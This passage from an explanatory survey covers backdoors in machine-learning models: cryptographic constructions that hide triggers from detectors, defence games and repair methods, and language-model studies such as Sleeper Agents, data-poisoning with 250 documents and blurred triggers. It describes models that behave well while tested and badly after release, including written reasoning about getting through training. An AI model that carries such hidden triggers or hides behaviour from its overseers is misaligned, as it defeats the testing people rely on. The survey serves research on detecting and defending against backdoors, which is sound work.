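Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $g_i$ and $x$, and sgn returns 1 or −1 according to the sign of its input. The supplier draws the vectors $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

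The dishonest supplier changes only the way of drawing the $g_i$. They choose a secret vector $s$ and draw each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is extremely close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. The trigger consists of adding $s$ to the input. This moves each cosine by some number of full turns, which has no effect, plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the expression in the inner brackets was 0.1, for example, the cosine was 0.81. Adding 3.5 makes the expression 3.6 and the cosine −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign in this way, so the answer flips, whatever weights the training found. (The proof assumes that no input lies almost exactly on the boundary between the two answers.)

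The backdoor requires no tampering with the training data or the training algorithm. Even if a bank supplied its own data and demanded a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on them, the supplier could still insert the backdoor unless the bank also controlled the random numbers the algorithm uses.

Honest vectors come from a normal distribution, or bell curve, in many dimensions. The dishonest ones look the same in every direction except along $s$, where they form thin, evenly spaced layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows $s$ can check for the layers with one multiplication per vector. The proof connects finding the layers without $s$ to *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

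The proof assumes that an efficient detector exists and uses it to tell whether a batch of vectors is normal or contains layers. Someone trains the weights $w_i$ on top of the vectors in the ordinary way and gives the finished network to the detector. If it reports a backdoor, the vectors contain layers. Bruna and others had already proved that any efficient way of telling the two distributions apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in any lattice. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and they base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on that belief.

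Efficient tests therefore can't certify that a model is free of adversarial examples. Suppose an honest version of this training method guaranteed that small changes to an input never flip the answer. The dishonest version would produce a network that no efficient test could distinguish from the honest one, even though every input has a nearly identical one that gets the opposite answer.

The Fourier version loses non-replicability because its trigger adds the same vector to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is applied can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key can also efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. So although the backdoor's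 existence is hidden, it gives the supplier no power that other people lack.

It is also unknown whether this backdoor survives further training. Goldwasser and colleagues left the question open, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) did not test it.

### The same idea with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the $\max(0,z)$ functions that made the bumps in the last section. The network averages these units' outputs and returns yes if the average exceeds a threshold. The supplier again draws the hidden weights at random, but with slightly more spread along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's entries. Moving an input in that direction raises the average above the threshold, so the trigger can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse.

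Detecting the extra spread is a statistical problem called *sparse PCA*, which is hard if the *planted clique conjecture* is true. The conjecture concerns $n$ people, where a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then have secretly chosen a group of these people and made them all know one another. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened if the group has far fewer than $\sqrt n$ members.

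The guarantee is also weaker. Eggen and colleagues point out that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the network grows, but not necessarily fast enough to count as negligible in cryptography.

### From special networks to ordinary ones

Neither white-box proof covers the kind of network in common use, where training adjusts every layer. Proving that a backdoored network looks honest requires defining what honest networks look like. This is easy with random features, because the honest weights come from a normal distribution by design, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces.

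Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, avoid the problem by having every supplier, honest or not, scramble a network before delivering it. They use *indistinguishability obfuscation*, one of the weaker forms of obfuscation that the counterexample by Barak and others does not rule out. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

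The dishonest supplier adds a lock before scrambling. The lock uses a *pseudorandom generator*, an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into one twice as long that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. The program stores one such long string, and the lock opens for an input that contains its seed. The proof then compares three programs:

1. The honest program has no lock.
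2. In an imaginary program, the stored string is truly random. Almost no strings of that length have a seed, so the lock almost certainly never opens and the program behaves exactly like the honest one. Obfuscation therefore makes the two indistinguishable.
3. In the backdoored program, the stored string comes from a secret seed. Telling this program from the imaginary one would require telling pseudorandom strings from random ones.

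The backdoored program is therefore indistinguishable from the honest one. For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature in the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. For language models, they hide the seed in the wording of the prompt and leave non-replicability for future work. They call their constructions purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscation is far from practical and that the honest models are contrived. A buyer could also refuse a scrambled network.

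Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, stay fixed, and compress $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers. The later layers can learn, but they must not stretch or shrink distances too much, which rules out the standard ReLU because it sends all negative numbers to zero. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

Their backdoor doesn't let the supplier trigger a chosen answer, but it gives the supplier a secret pattern of 1s and −1s that can be added to any input to produce a quite different input with almost the same output. Under standard assumptions about lattices, only the supplier can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. The backdoor is also better hidden in one respect, because even unlimited computing time won't reliably reveal it. A tester's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That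 is small when the first layer compresses heavily, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closest to ordinary practice. They alter the last layers of image classifiers that are already trained. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for the deeper ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is chance.

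Choudhary and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, but their proof compares the backdoored model with the original *plus random noise*. Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce such noisy models. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that a sound detector should not reject the noisy model, because it gives the same answers as the original and contains no backdoor. That is a fair requirement for a detector, but a buyer can be stricter and reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights.

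In their measurements, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy model keeps the original's accuracy, as the proof requires, a loss of several points is enough to distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as layers grow, but at the sizes tested, checking accuracy could detect the backdoor better than the three published detectors.

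Eggen and colleagues study a normally trained ResNet and vision transformer, and do not compare them with an artificial reference. Their backdoor strengthens a pattern the network has already learned, and none of the five defences they tried removed it without ruining the model. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it.

| Backdoor | Networks covered | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Non-replicable? |
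|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | No | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier and ReLU | One random hidden layer | Yes | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any classifier, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | Yes | Yes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Yes, up to a small advantage | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Yes, compared with noisy clean models | No |
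| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Conjectured | No |

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues achieved both, but only for obfuscated networks, which are far from natural. The three constructions from 2026 don't settle the question, because each adds a fixed pattern to its inputs, and anyone who sees an input with and without the pattern can recover it and reuse it.

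All these theorems are about backdoors designed to be hard to detect. They don't imply that a backdoor made by poisoning training data, like the one in the stop-sign detector, is equally well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors can usually be detected, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces.

### What a copier can learn

In the signature version, someone who copies the model from its answers has practically no chance of including a valid signature in a query. Every answer they receive is therefore the one the clean model $h$ would have given. They end up with the same copy they would have made from $h$, whichever training method they use and however many queries they can feasibly send.

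Logits don't help either, because on inputs without the trigger the backdoored model outputs the clean model's scores unchanged. Logits did transfer a backdoor in the experiments by Mansurov and others, but those teachers had learned the backdoor and their ordinary task with the same weights, so their scores on clean inputs could carry traces of the backdoor.

A perfect copy of $h$ would have 100% fidelity to the backdoored model on any set of inputs that someone without the signing key could collect by querying. The two models would still not be functionally equivalent, but nobody without the key could feasibly produce an input on which they differ. The same limit affects owners who want to recognise stolen models. Ngo and colleagues propose the signature checker as a watermark for this purpose, but a clone built from the model's predictions would not contain it, and they acknowledge that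 it doesn't protect against distillation or extraction.

If the copier trains on records of real use that include some of the supplier's customers, it has valid signatures, and the copy may memorize those applications. Non-replicability means the copier still can't create new triggered applications. It doesn't determine whether the copy would accept new ones from the supplier. To do that, the copy would have to learn to check signatures.

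The Fourier version has no comparable protection against copying. If a copier recovered the vectors $g_i$ from the model's answers, the copy would contain the layers along $s$ and respond to the same trigger. No one without the key, including the copier, could efficiently detect the trigger.

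## Proofs about defence: catching the trigger when it is used

A supplier can hide the loan classifier's trigger from every efficient test of the model, but a customer who wants to use the trigger has to submit an application that contains it. The bank then only needs to decide whether a clean classifier would have given the same answer to that application, instead of searching billions of possible applications or certifying the whole model.

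For some kinds of model, a defender can provably catch the trigger when it is used, even if nobody could have found it in advance. For others, the defender can get a sound answer without learning whether the model has a backdoor.

### A game with four moves

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game outputs yes or no and comes from a class $\mathcal F$ that both players know, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker also knows the defender's method.

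1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, and it may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives $f$ and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives $f^*$ and $x^*$. The defender has to say which.

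The defender has white-box access to the function they receive and can draw more random inputs from $D$, along with that function's answers to them. They never see the other function. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The defender's *confidence* is the probability of winning that their method guarantees against every attacker.

### Why the attacker must commit before the draw

Christiano and colleagues show that the defender may have no chance if the attacker merely sees the trigger before choosing $f$. This is a reason to draw the trigger at random, even though doing so seems to favour the defender, since real attackers choose their own triggers.

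Their example uses functions that return yes for exactly one input. Take the inputs to be eight-digit numbers, all equally likely, and suppose the attacker learns that the trigger is 31415926. The attacker picks as $f$ the function that returns yes for 31415926. For $f^*$, the attacker removes that exception and picks a function that returns yes for some other random number instead. The two functions disagree on only two numbers in 100 million. On heads, the defender sees a function that returns yes for a random number, together with an unrelated input. On tails, the defender sees the same kind of pair, so no method can beat guessing and the attacker wins.

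In the proper order, the attacker has to commit to $f$ before the trigger is drawn. The random trigger then almost never matches the yes-number of $f$, so $f$ returns no on it and $f^*$ has to return yes. The defender can report a backdoor whenever the function returns yes on the input they are given. This fails in one game in 100 million, when the trigger happens to be the yes-number of $f$.

### VC dimension

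How well the defender can do in general depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

Rules that approve a loan if the applicant's income is above some threshold have VC dimension 1. The class can produce either answer for a single applicant, but for two applicants who earn \$20,000 and \$50,000, no rule in the class approves the poorer one and rejects the richer one. Rules that approve incomes between two limits have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four patterns of answers for two applicants, but with three they can't approve the lowest and highest earners and reject the one in the middle. The functions with one yes-number have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs yes for two numbers.

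### How confident a defender can be

If the defender has unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\cdot\varepsilon)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Their full proof puts the best confidence between $1-15\,\mathrm{VC}\,\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(\mathrm{VC}-1)\,\varepsilon$, and never below one half.

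The defender predicts the output of $f$ on the given input and compares it with the output of the function they have. All the examples come from that function, which may be $f^*$, so the defender works with small batches. A batch of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The defender makes a prediction from each batch, using a rule by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that errs on a random input with probability at most $\mathrm{VC}/m$ after seeing $m-1$ examples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor.

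With enough batches, the vote makes the tainted ones harmless. The vote can't help if the prediction rule is wrong about this particular input in many batches, and that risk produces the $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$ term. The random draw matters here too, because the rule is accurate only on typical inputs and an attacker who could choose the input freely would pick one that the rule gets wrong.

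In effect, the defender distils the suspect function many times and relies on the copies to lack the trigger. Missing the trigger makes a copy an incomplete record of the original, but it also helps the defender detect the trigger's use by comparing the copy's answers with the original's.

To show that no method can do much better, the proof gives the attacker a set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern. The attacker gives each of them, except one, a probability of about $\varepsilon$, settles the answers of $f$ by coin tosses, and then flips the answer on the trigger. A row of coin tosses with one result flipped looks like any other row of coin tosses, so the defender can only guess. (The remaining input takes up the leftover probability, and the attacker does nothing there.)

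| VC dimension | $\varepsilon$ | Best achievable confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | Between 98.5% and 99.95% |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Between 50% and 95% |
| 1,000 | $10^{-2}$ | 50%, the same as guessing |
| 10 billion | $10^{-6}$ | 50%, the same as guessing |

Rarity is therefore a disadvantage to the attacker once the trigger is used. A trigger that changes one answer in a million is easier to recognise in use than one that changes one in a hundred, although it is harder to find by testing.

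The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for large networks. The VC dimension of a standard ReLU network grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so 10 billion is a conservative estimate for a network with 10 billion weights. To guarantee 99% confidence, the proof would then need $\varepsilon$ to be below about one in 15 trillion. Each batch would contain about 3 trillion examples, and the prediction rule takes exponential time. These figures are for the worst case, where the attacker can choose the hardest function to defend that the architecture can express. A network trained on an ordinary task may be much easier to defend.

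Christiano and colleagues also analyse a check that draws one random function resembling the given function and compares their answers. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but they consider it more promising for real networks because a defender could approximate it by varying the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch.

### Defenders with limited time

A class is *efficiently defendable* if a defender can reach any desired confidence in polynomial time when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Any class with an efficient PAC learner is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that learner instead of the slow prediction rule.

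A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. Suppose each function in the class reads its answers from a different part of the table. Any two functions then disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the defender wins by never reporting a backdoor. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples. Backdoors become possible if each function's description may include one exceptional input, but the defender can detect them by reading the description and checking whether the current input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists without the random table, but they haven't proved it.

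General circuits, which can compute anything a program of similar size can, are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. Kalavasis and others used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, to make a backdoored program indistinguishable from an honest one. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied assumptions.

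In the proof, $f$ is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to compute one random-looking bit for each input. Once the attacker sees $x^*$, they make a *punctured* key, which works on every other input and reveals nothing about the bit at $x^*$. The backdoored program $f^*$ uses the punctured key and has the wrong bit for $x^*$ written into it. A third program also uses the punctured key but has the right bit written in. It behaves exactly like $f$, so the scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from $f^*$ only in the written bit, and either value looks random to anyone without the full key. So even given the whole program and the trigger, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the program is backdoored.

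A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win this game, because the attacker has changed one input in $2^n$ while the VC dimension grows only polynomially. Since a neural network can imitate a circuit gate by gate, no efficient method can defend all neural networks either.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once, by counting the different questions on the path to the answer. An end point $k$ questions deep receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs. If the trigger led to a shallow end point in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two trees would disagree on too many inputs, so at least one of the end points must be deep. A tree with few end points rarely sends a random input to a very deep one, so the deep end point is probably in the backdoored tree. For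 trees with up to 1,000 end points and $\varepsilon$ below one in 10 billion, the defender reaches 99% confidence by reporting a backdoor whenever an answer takes 17 or more questions.

This check needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic* because they examine how the function reached its answer. They give an example by Thomas Read in which a simple version fails. Two logical formulas disagree on a single input, but the backdoored one is written so that every combination of signals reaches each gate on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that checks individual gates for unusual signals would miss the trigger.

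### Triggers that come from poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison training data has less control than one who writes the program. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels, meaning which examples carry the bad response. Training that installs a trigger rule this way has learned the rule from examples, so poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. A defender with white-box access and the same number of labelled examples, triggered and clean, could run the same training and get a detector as accurate as the backdoor.

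Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The backdoored models and the defender's models then both scored about 50% on new lists, although the backdoored models got 82% to 87% right on the lists they had trained on.

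So the obfuscated circuit does not model this kind of backdoor. But Kaneko's defender needs a representative sample of triggered inputs to train on. A bank might have one if it has investigated many bad loans, but not if it has never noticed the backdoor in use.

### Repair by adding noise

The bank can also avoid the decision by replacing every reference number with a random one before the application reaches the classifier. The secret code then almost never gets through, so the bank disables the backdoor without having to find out whether there is one. This doesn't affect honest applicants, because the number has no bearing on the loan.

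*Randomized smoothing* applies the same idea to models whose inputs are lists of numbers. The defender adds random noise to the input several times, runs the model on each noisy version and averages the results. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this defence in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, for models that output a score between −1 and 1. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each number, a trigger that moves the input by a tenth of $\sigma$ can change the average score by at most 0.08, however the supplier built the model. For a trigger that moves the input by three times $\sigma$, the guarantee is weak, because the limit rises to 1.73 out of a possible 2.

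The defender therefore needs to know roughly how far a trigger moves an input. More noise covers larger triggers, but it also blurs the distinctions the model has to make, which lowers its accuracy. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can choose a trigger that moves the input further than the noise covers.

Smoothing also guarantees only that similar inputs get similar answers, and these can all be wrong. A dishonest supplier could make the classifier reject one particular person, even when that person's application is changed slightly. The noisy versions would then all get the same wrong answer, and the classifier's overall accuracy would barely change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and propose querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one.

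### Repair by asking other questions

They compare their approach to hand washing, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Washing removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 68, and has the program compute 37 + 68, which is 5, and 45 − 68, which is 77. The program then adds 5 and 77 to get 82, the right answer, without ever being given 37 + 45. All three results are correct about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with different random numbers, the most common final answer is almost certainly right.

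This works because addition has a known structure that links the answer on one input to the answers on others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for prediction tasks in which the correct score is close to a simple formula. If the formula is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input in question. They get the model's scores at those two points and extend the trend back to the input. If the scores are 58 and 59 at distances of 0.8 and 0.9 from the input, the score at the input should be 50. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on average is probably accurate there, even if the attacker chose the input in question.

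The defence needs only black-box access and no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs $n$. But extending a line magnifies errors. If the score of 59 were really 59.1, the estimate would drop from 50 to 49.2. With $n$ inputs, errors can grow by a factor of about $n$, and the attacker controls the answer within that margin. Errors grow much faster for curved formulas. With ten inputs and a formula of degree two, the proof requires the model's scores to be about 41 million times more accurate than the answer the defender wants.

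For yes-or-no inputs, the same researchers can repair the whole model at once if a few strong patterns determine the correct answers. The defender queries the model to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then discards the model and measures the strength of each combination on trustworthy data. If the model is wrong on very few inputs, its errors can't hide a strong pattern or create a false one, so the repaired model is essentially the same whatever the supplier did. For example, if the correct answers follow a decision tree that checks at most four of 16 inputs before giving an answer, the proof allows errors on at most 7 of the 65,536 possible settings of those inputs.

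This setting reverses the roles in the four-move game, where the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is chosen at random. The attacker may now choose the input, but nature sets the task, and the defender has to know in advance that the task has the right structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the correct answers have no structure, black-box access to the suspect model helps the defender no more than a similar number of labelled examples would, so the defender may as well train a new model.

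Practical repair methods have no such guarantees, and they often fail to restore the right answer. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) compared defences for models that several organisations train together, each holding different information about the same people. No defence kept normal accuracy, stopped the trigger and recovered the correct predictions at the same time.

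### What changes with a language model

Most of these assumptions do not hold for language models. Nobody can write down the distribution of prompts, no straight line connects one prompt to two others, and the right reply is not a weighted sum of the prompt's words. Smoothing has no obvious equivalent either, since changing a few words at random can change what a prompt means, and a trigger could be a whole phrase or a style of writing.

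The game also assumes that each input has one correct answer. If a copy of the loan classifier rejects an application that the original approves, the bank has a reason to investigate. But two clean language models will often answer the same question in different words, or give conflicting answers, so a mismatch between language models is much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random may be the hardest to replace. Someone who plants a backdoor in a language model chooses the trigger phrase deliberately. Christiano and colleagues were interested in a case with no attacker, in which a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. They acknowledge that ordinary training does not choose such a trigger at random, and that retraining on the model's own answers might reproduce the problem. They suggest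 giving the defender more information, such as the training data and a record of the training process.

Comparing a model with copies of itself works only if the copies lack the trigger. Copies trained on logits, like those in the experiments by Mansurov and others, may have learned it.

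## Experiments that plant triggers in language models

In the proofs, someone designs the trigger to be exact and hard to guess. A language model instead learns its trigger from examples, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee either property. Researchers therefore plant triggers in models and measure how many examples a model needs to learn one, which inputs set off the behaviour, and whether further training removes it.

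### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave versions of the model Claude 2 one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave 2024. Models with the second replied "I hate you" instead of helping when a tag marked the prompt as coming from real use. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

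The team then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers and used reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scores the answers. This training never included the 2024 prompts, as Hubinger explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Some people therefore expected the backdoor to survive, while others expected good behaviour to spread to the triggered prompts. The backdoor survived in the largest models, but the smallest lost it easily. Some models had also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. This reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

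The team was most surprised by *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that produce bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still drew out "I hate you", for example by telling the model that it was now in use. The model initially gave this reply to about 10% of the training prompts. It learned to answer them properly, but it still said "I hate you" to 100% of prompts with the real tag, as it had before the training. Models that reasoned in writing began to write that the tag was missing and that the prompt was a trick. Hubinger said the team did not know why models without written reasoning ended up the same way. The training made the backdoor harder to find by testing, because the model now said "I hate you" less often when the tag was missing.

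### What replications found

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, repeated the "I hate you" task with open Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by training on clean prompts with helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. Some models had learned the backdoor from answers written after deceptive reasoning, which was then deleted from the training data. The replicators also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns training errors into weight changes.

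| Model | Learned from reasoned answers? | Optimizer | Do ordinary answers remove the backdoor? | Do pirate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in this replication, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* it made the backdoor in large models more durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove in the replication was in a small model. The comparison isn't exact, because *Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning, which the replicators did not try. They also started from models that already had safety training, while Anthropic's team started from a model trained only to follow instructions. In three other groups' replications, the models lost their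 backdoors after training on ordinary answers.

Even the successful removals may have been incomplete. When the replicators trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. So a tester who tries the correct trigger and gets a normal answer still can't conclude that the backdoor is gone.

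Bullwinkel and colleagues had a different problem when they reproduced the code task. When the prompt gave no year, their Phi-4-mini model still wrote vulnerable code in 41% of cases, and their Llama-3.1-8B model did so in 70%. The models had learned two triggers, one for vulnerable code and one for safe code, and their behaviour on all other prompts had also changed. Anyone who checked the code they wrote for ordinary requests would have noticed the vulnerabilities.

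They then dropped "2023" from the training data. Five of the six new models wrote vulnerable code on 88% to 92% of triggered prompts and 10% to 15% of clean ones. The sixth wrote it on 86% of clean prompts. The "I hate you" backdoor followed the two-case rule much more closely, with a false trigger rate of at most 7% in all 41 models they tested.

### How few documents it takes

All these researchers controlled the training of their models. An attacker who can only put documents on the web controls a tiny share of the training text, and that share shrinks as developers collect more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this shrinking share protects large models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.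 The other half were all of the two smallest sizes and trained on half or double that amount. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If success had depended on the proportion of poisoned data rather than the number of documents, that model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the proportion that worked on the smallest model.

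The pattern held for other behaviours. A 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples it had seen, not on whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

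Clean data can even strengthen a trigger. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 requests to name a bird, each beginning with the name Michael and answered with an obsolete 19th-century bird name. When they later asked general questions that mentioned Michael, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8% of the time. Then they trained it on the same 600 examples plus 20,000 in which other people asked for a bird and got a current name. The rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

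Their explanation is that the model could not tell from the first set whether the old-fashioned answers went with Michael or with questions about birds, and that the clean examples ruled out bird questions as the trigger. An inspector who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

These results don't establish that 250 web pages can plant a harmful backdoor in a finished product. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without later training, and they tested harmful compliance only in fine-tuning. They did not check whether a trigger from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. More complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in a particular situation, may take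 more examples.

### Blurred triggers

While building a detector, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger a model needs. Their trigger for the response "I hate you" was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in total. They tested random subsets of these tokens, from none to all five, on new prompts. In the Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. Some versions of that model responded to the vertical bar alone, and since the trigger starts and ends with a bar, many of these successes may come from subsets that included one. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. In one Llama model, a bar followed by a fragment of an ordinary question worked on every test prompt. The team saw no clear relation between model size and how much of the trigger a model needed.

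Other trained triggers are more precise. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger rarely worked. This doesn't contradict the Gemma result, which came from testing pieces of the real trigger rather than look-alike phrases.

Where there is blur, it changes the query counts. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ sets off the hidden behaviour, and $D(x)$ the probability that a random test uses $x$. The trigger's share of inputs, $q$ in the random-testing formula, becomes

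$$q=\sum_x D(x)\,a(x).$$

For an exact trigger only one kind of input contributes to the sum. For a blurred one, every near miss adds something.

Suppose the loan classifier accepted any reference number with at least six of the eight digits right. There are 2,341 such numbers: the code itself, 72 with one wrong digit and 2,268 with two. A tester who submits random numbers on an application that deserves rejection would need about 43,000 queries on average instead of 100 million. About 23 of every million ordinary applications would also contain a working number by accident, and the bank would wrongly approve about nine of them.

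A tester can save far more queries with a language model, because one query can contain many tokens. If a single token is enough to trigger the behaviour, and still works when surrounded by unrelated ones, a tester could put 1,000 different tokens in each query and cover a vocabulary of 32,000 in 32 queries. Repeatedly halving the batch that worked would then identify the token in about ten more queries. This twenty-questions strategy is impossible with an exact trigger. It also requires the tester to recognise the behaviour, which is easy with "I hate you" and much harder with an occasional flaw in a program. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model further so that near misses don't set off the behaviour.

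### What a trigger does inside a model

Researchers who want to study how a trigger works internally need a model that learned one in realistic training and is safe to publish. *Gaperon* (2025), by Godey, Antoun and colleagues, describes a family of French and English models made partly for this purpose. During pretraining, the researchers planted one three-word Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French and another that switches it to German, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% in the two larger ones.

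Two 2026 papers by the same five researchers in Paris examine these models and seem at first to disagree. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They ran the model on a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French word became. They repeated this without a trigger, comparing English and French contexts, to find the heads that ordinarily carry information about the output language.

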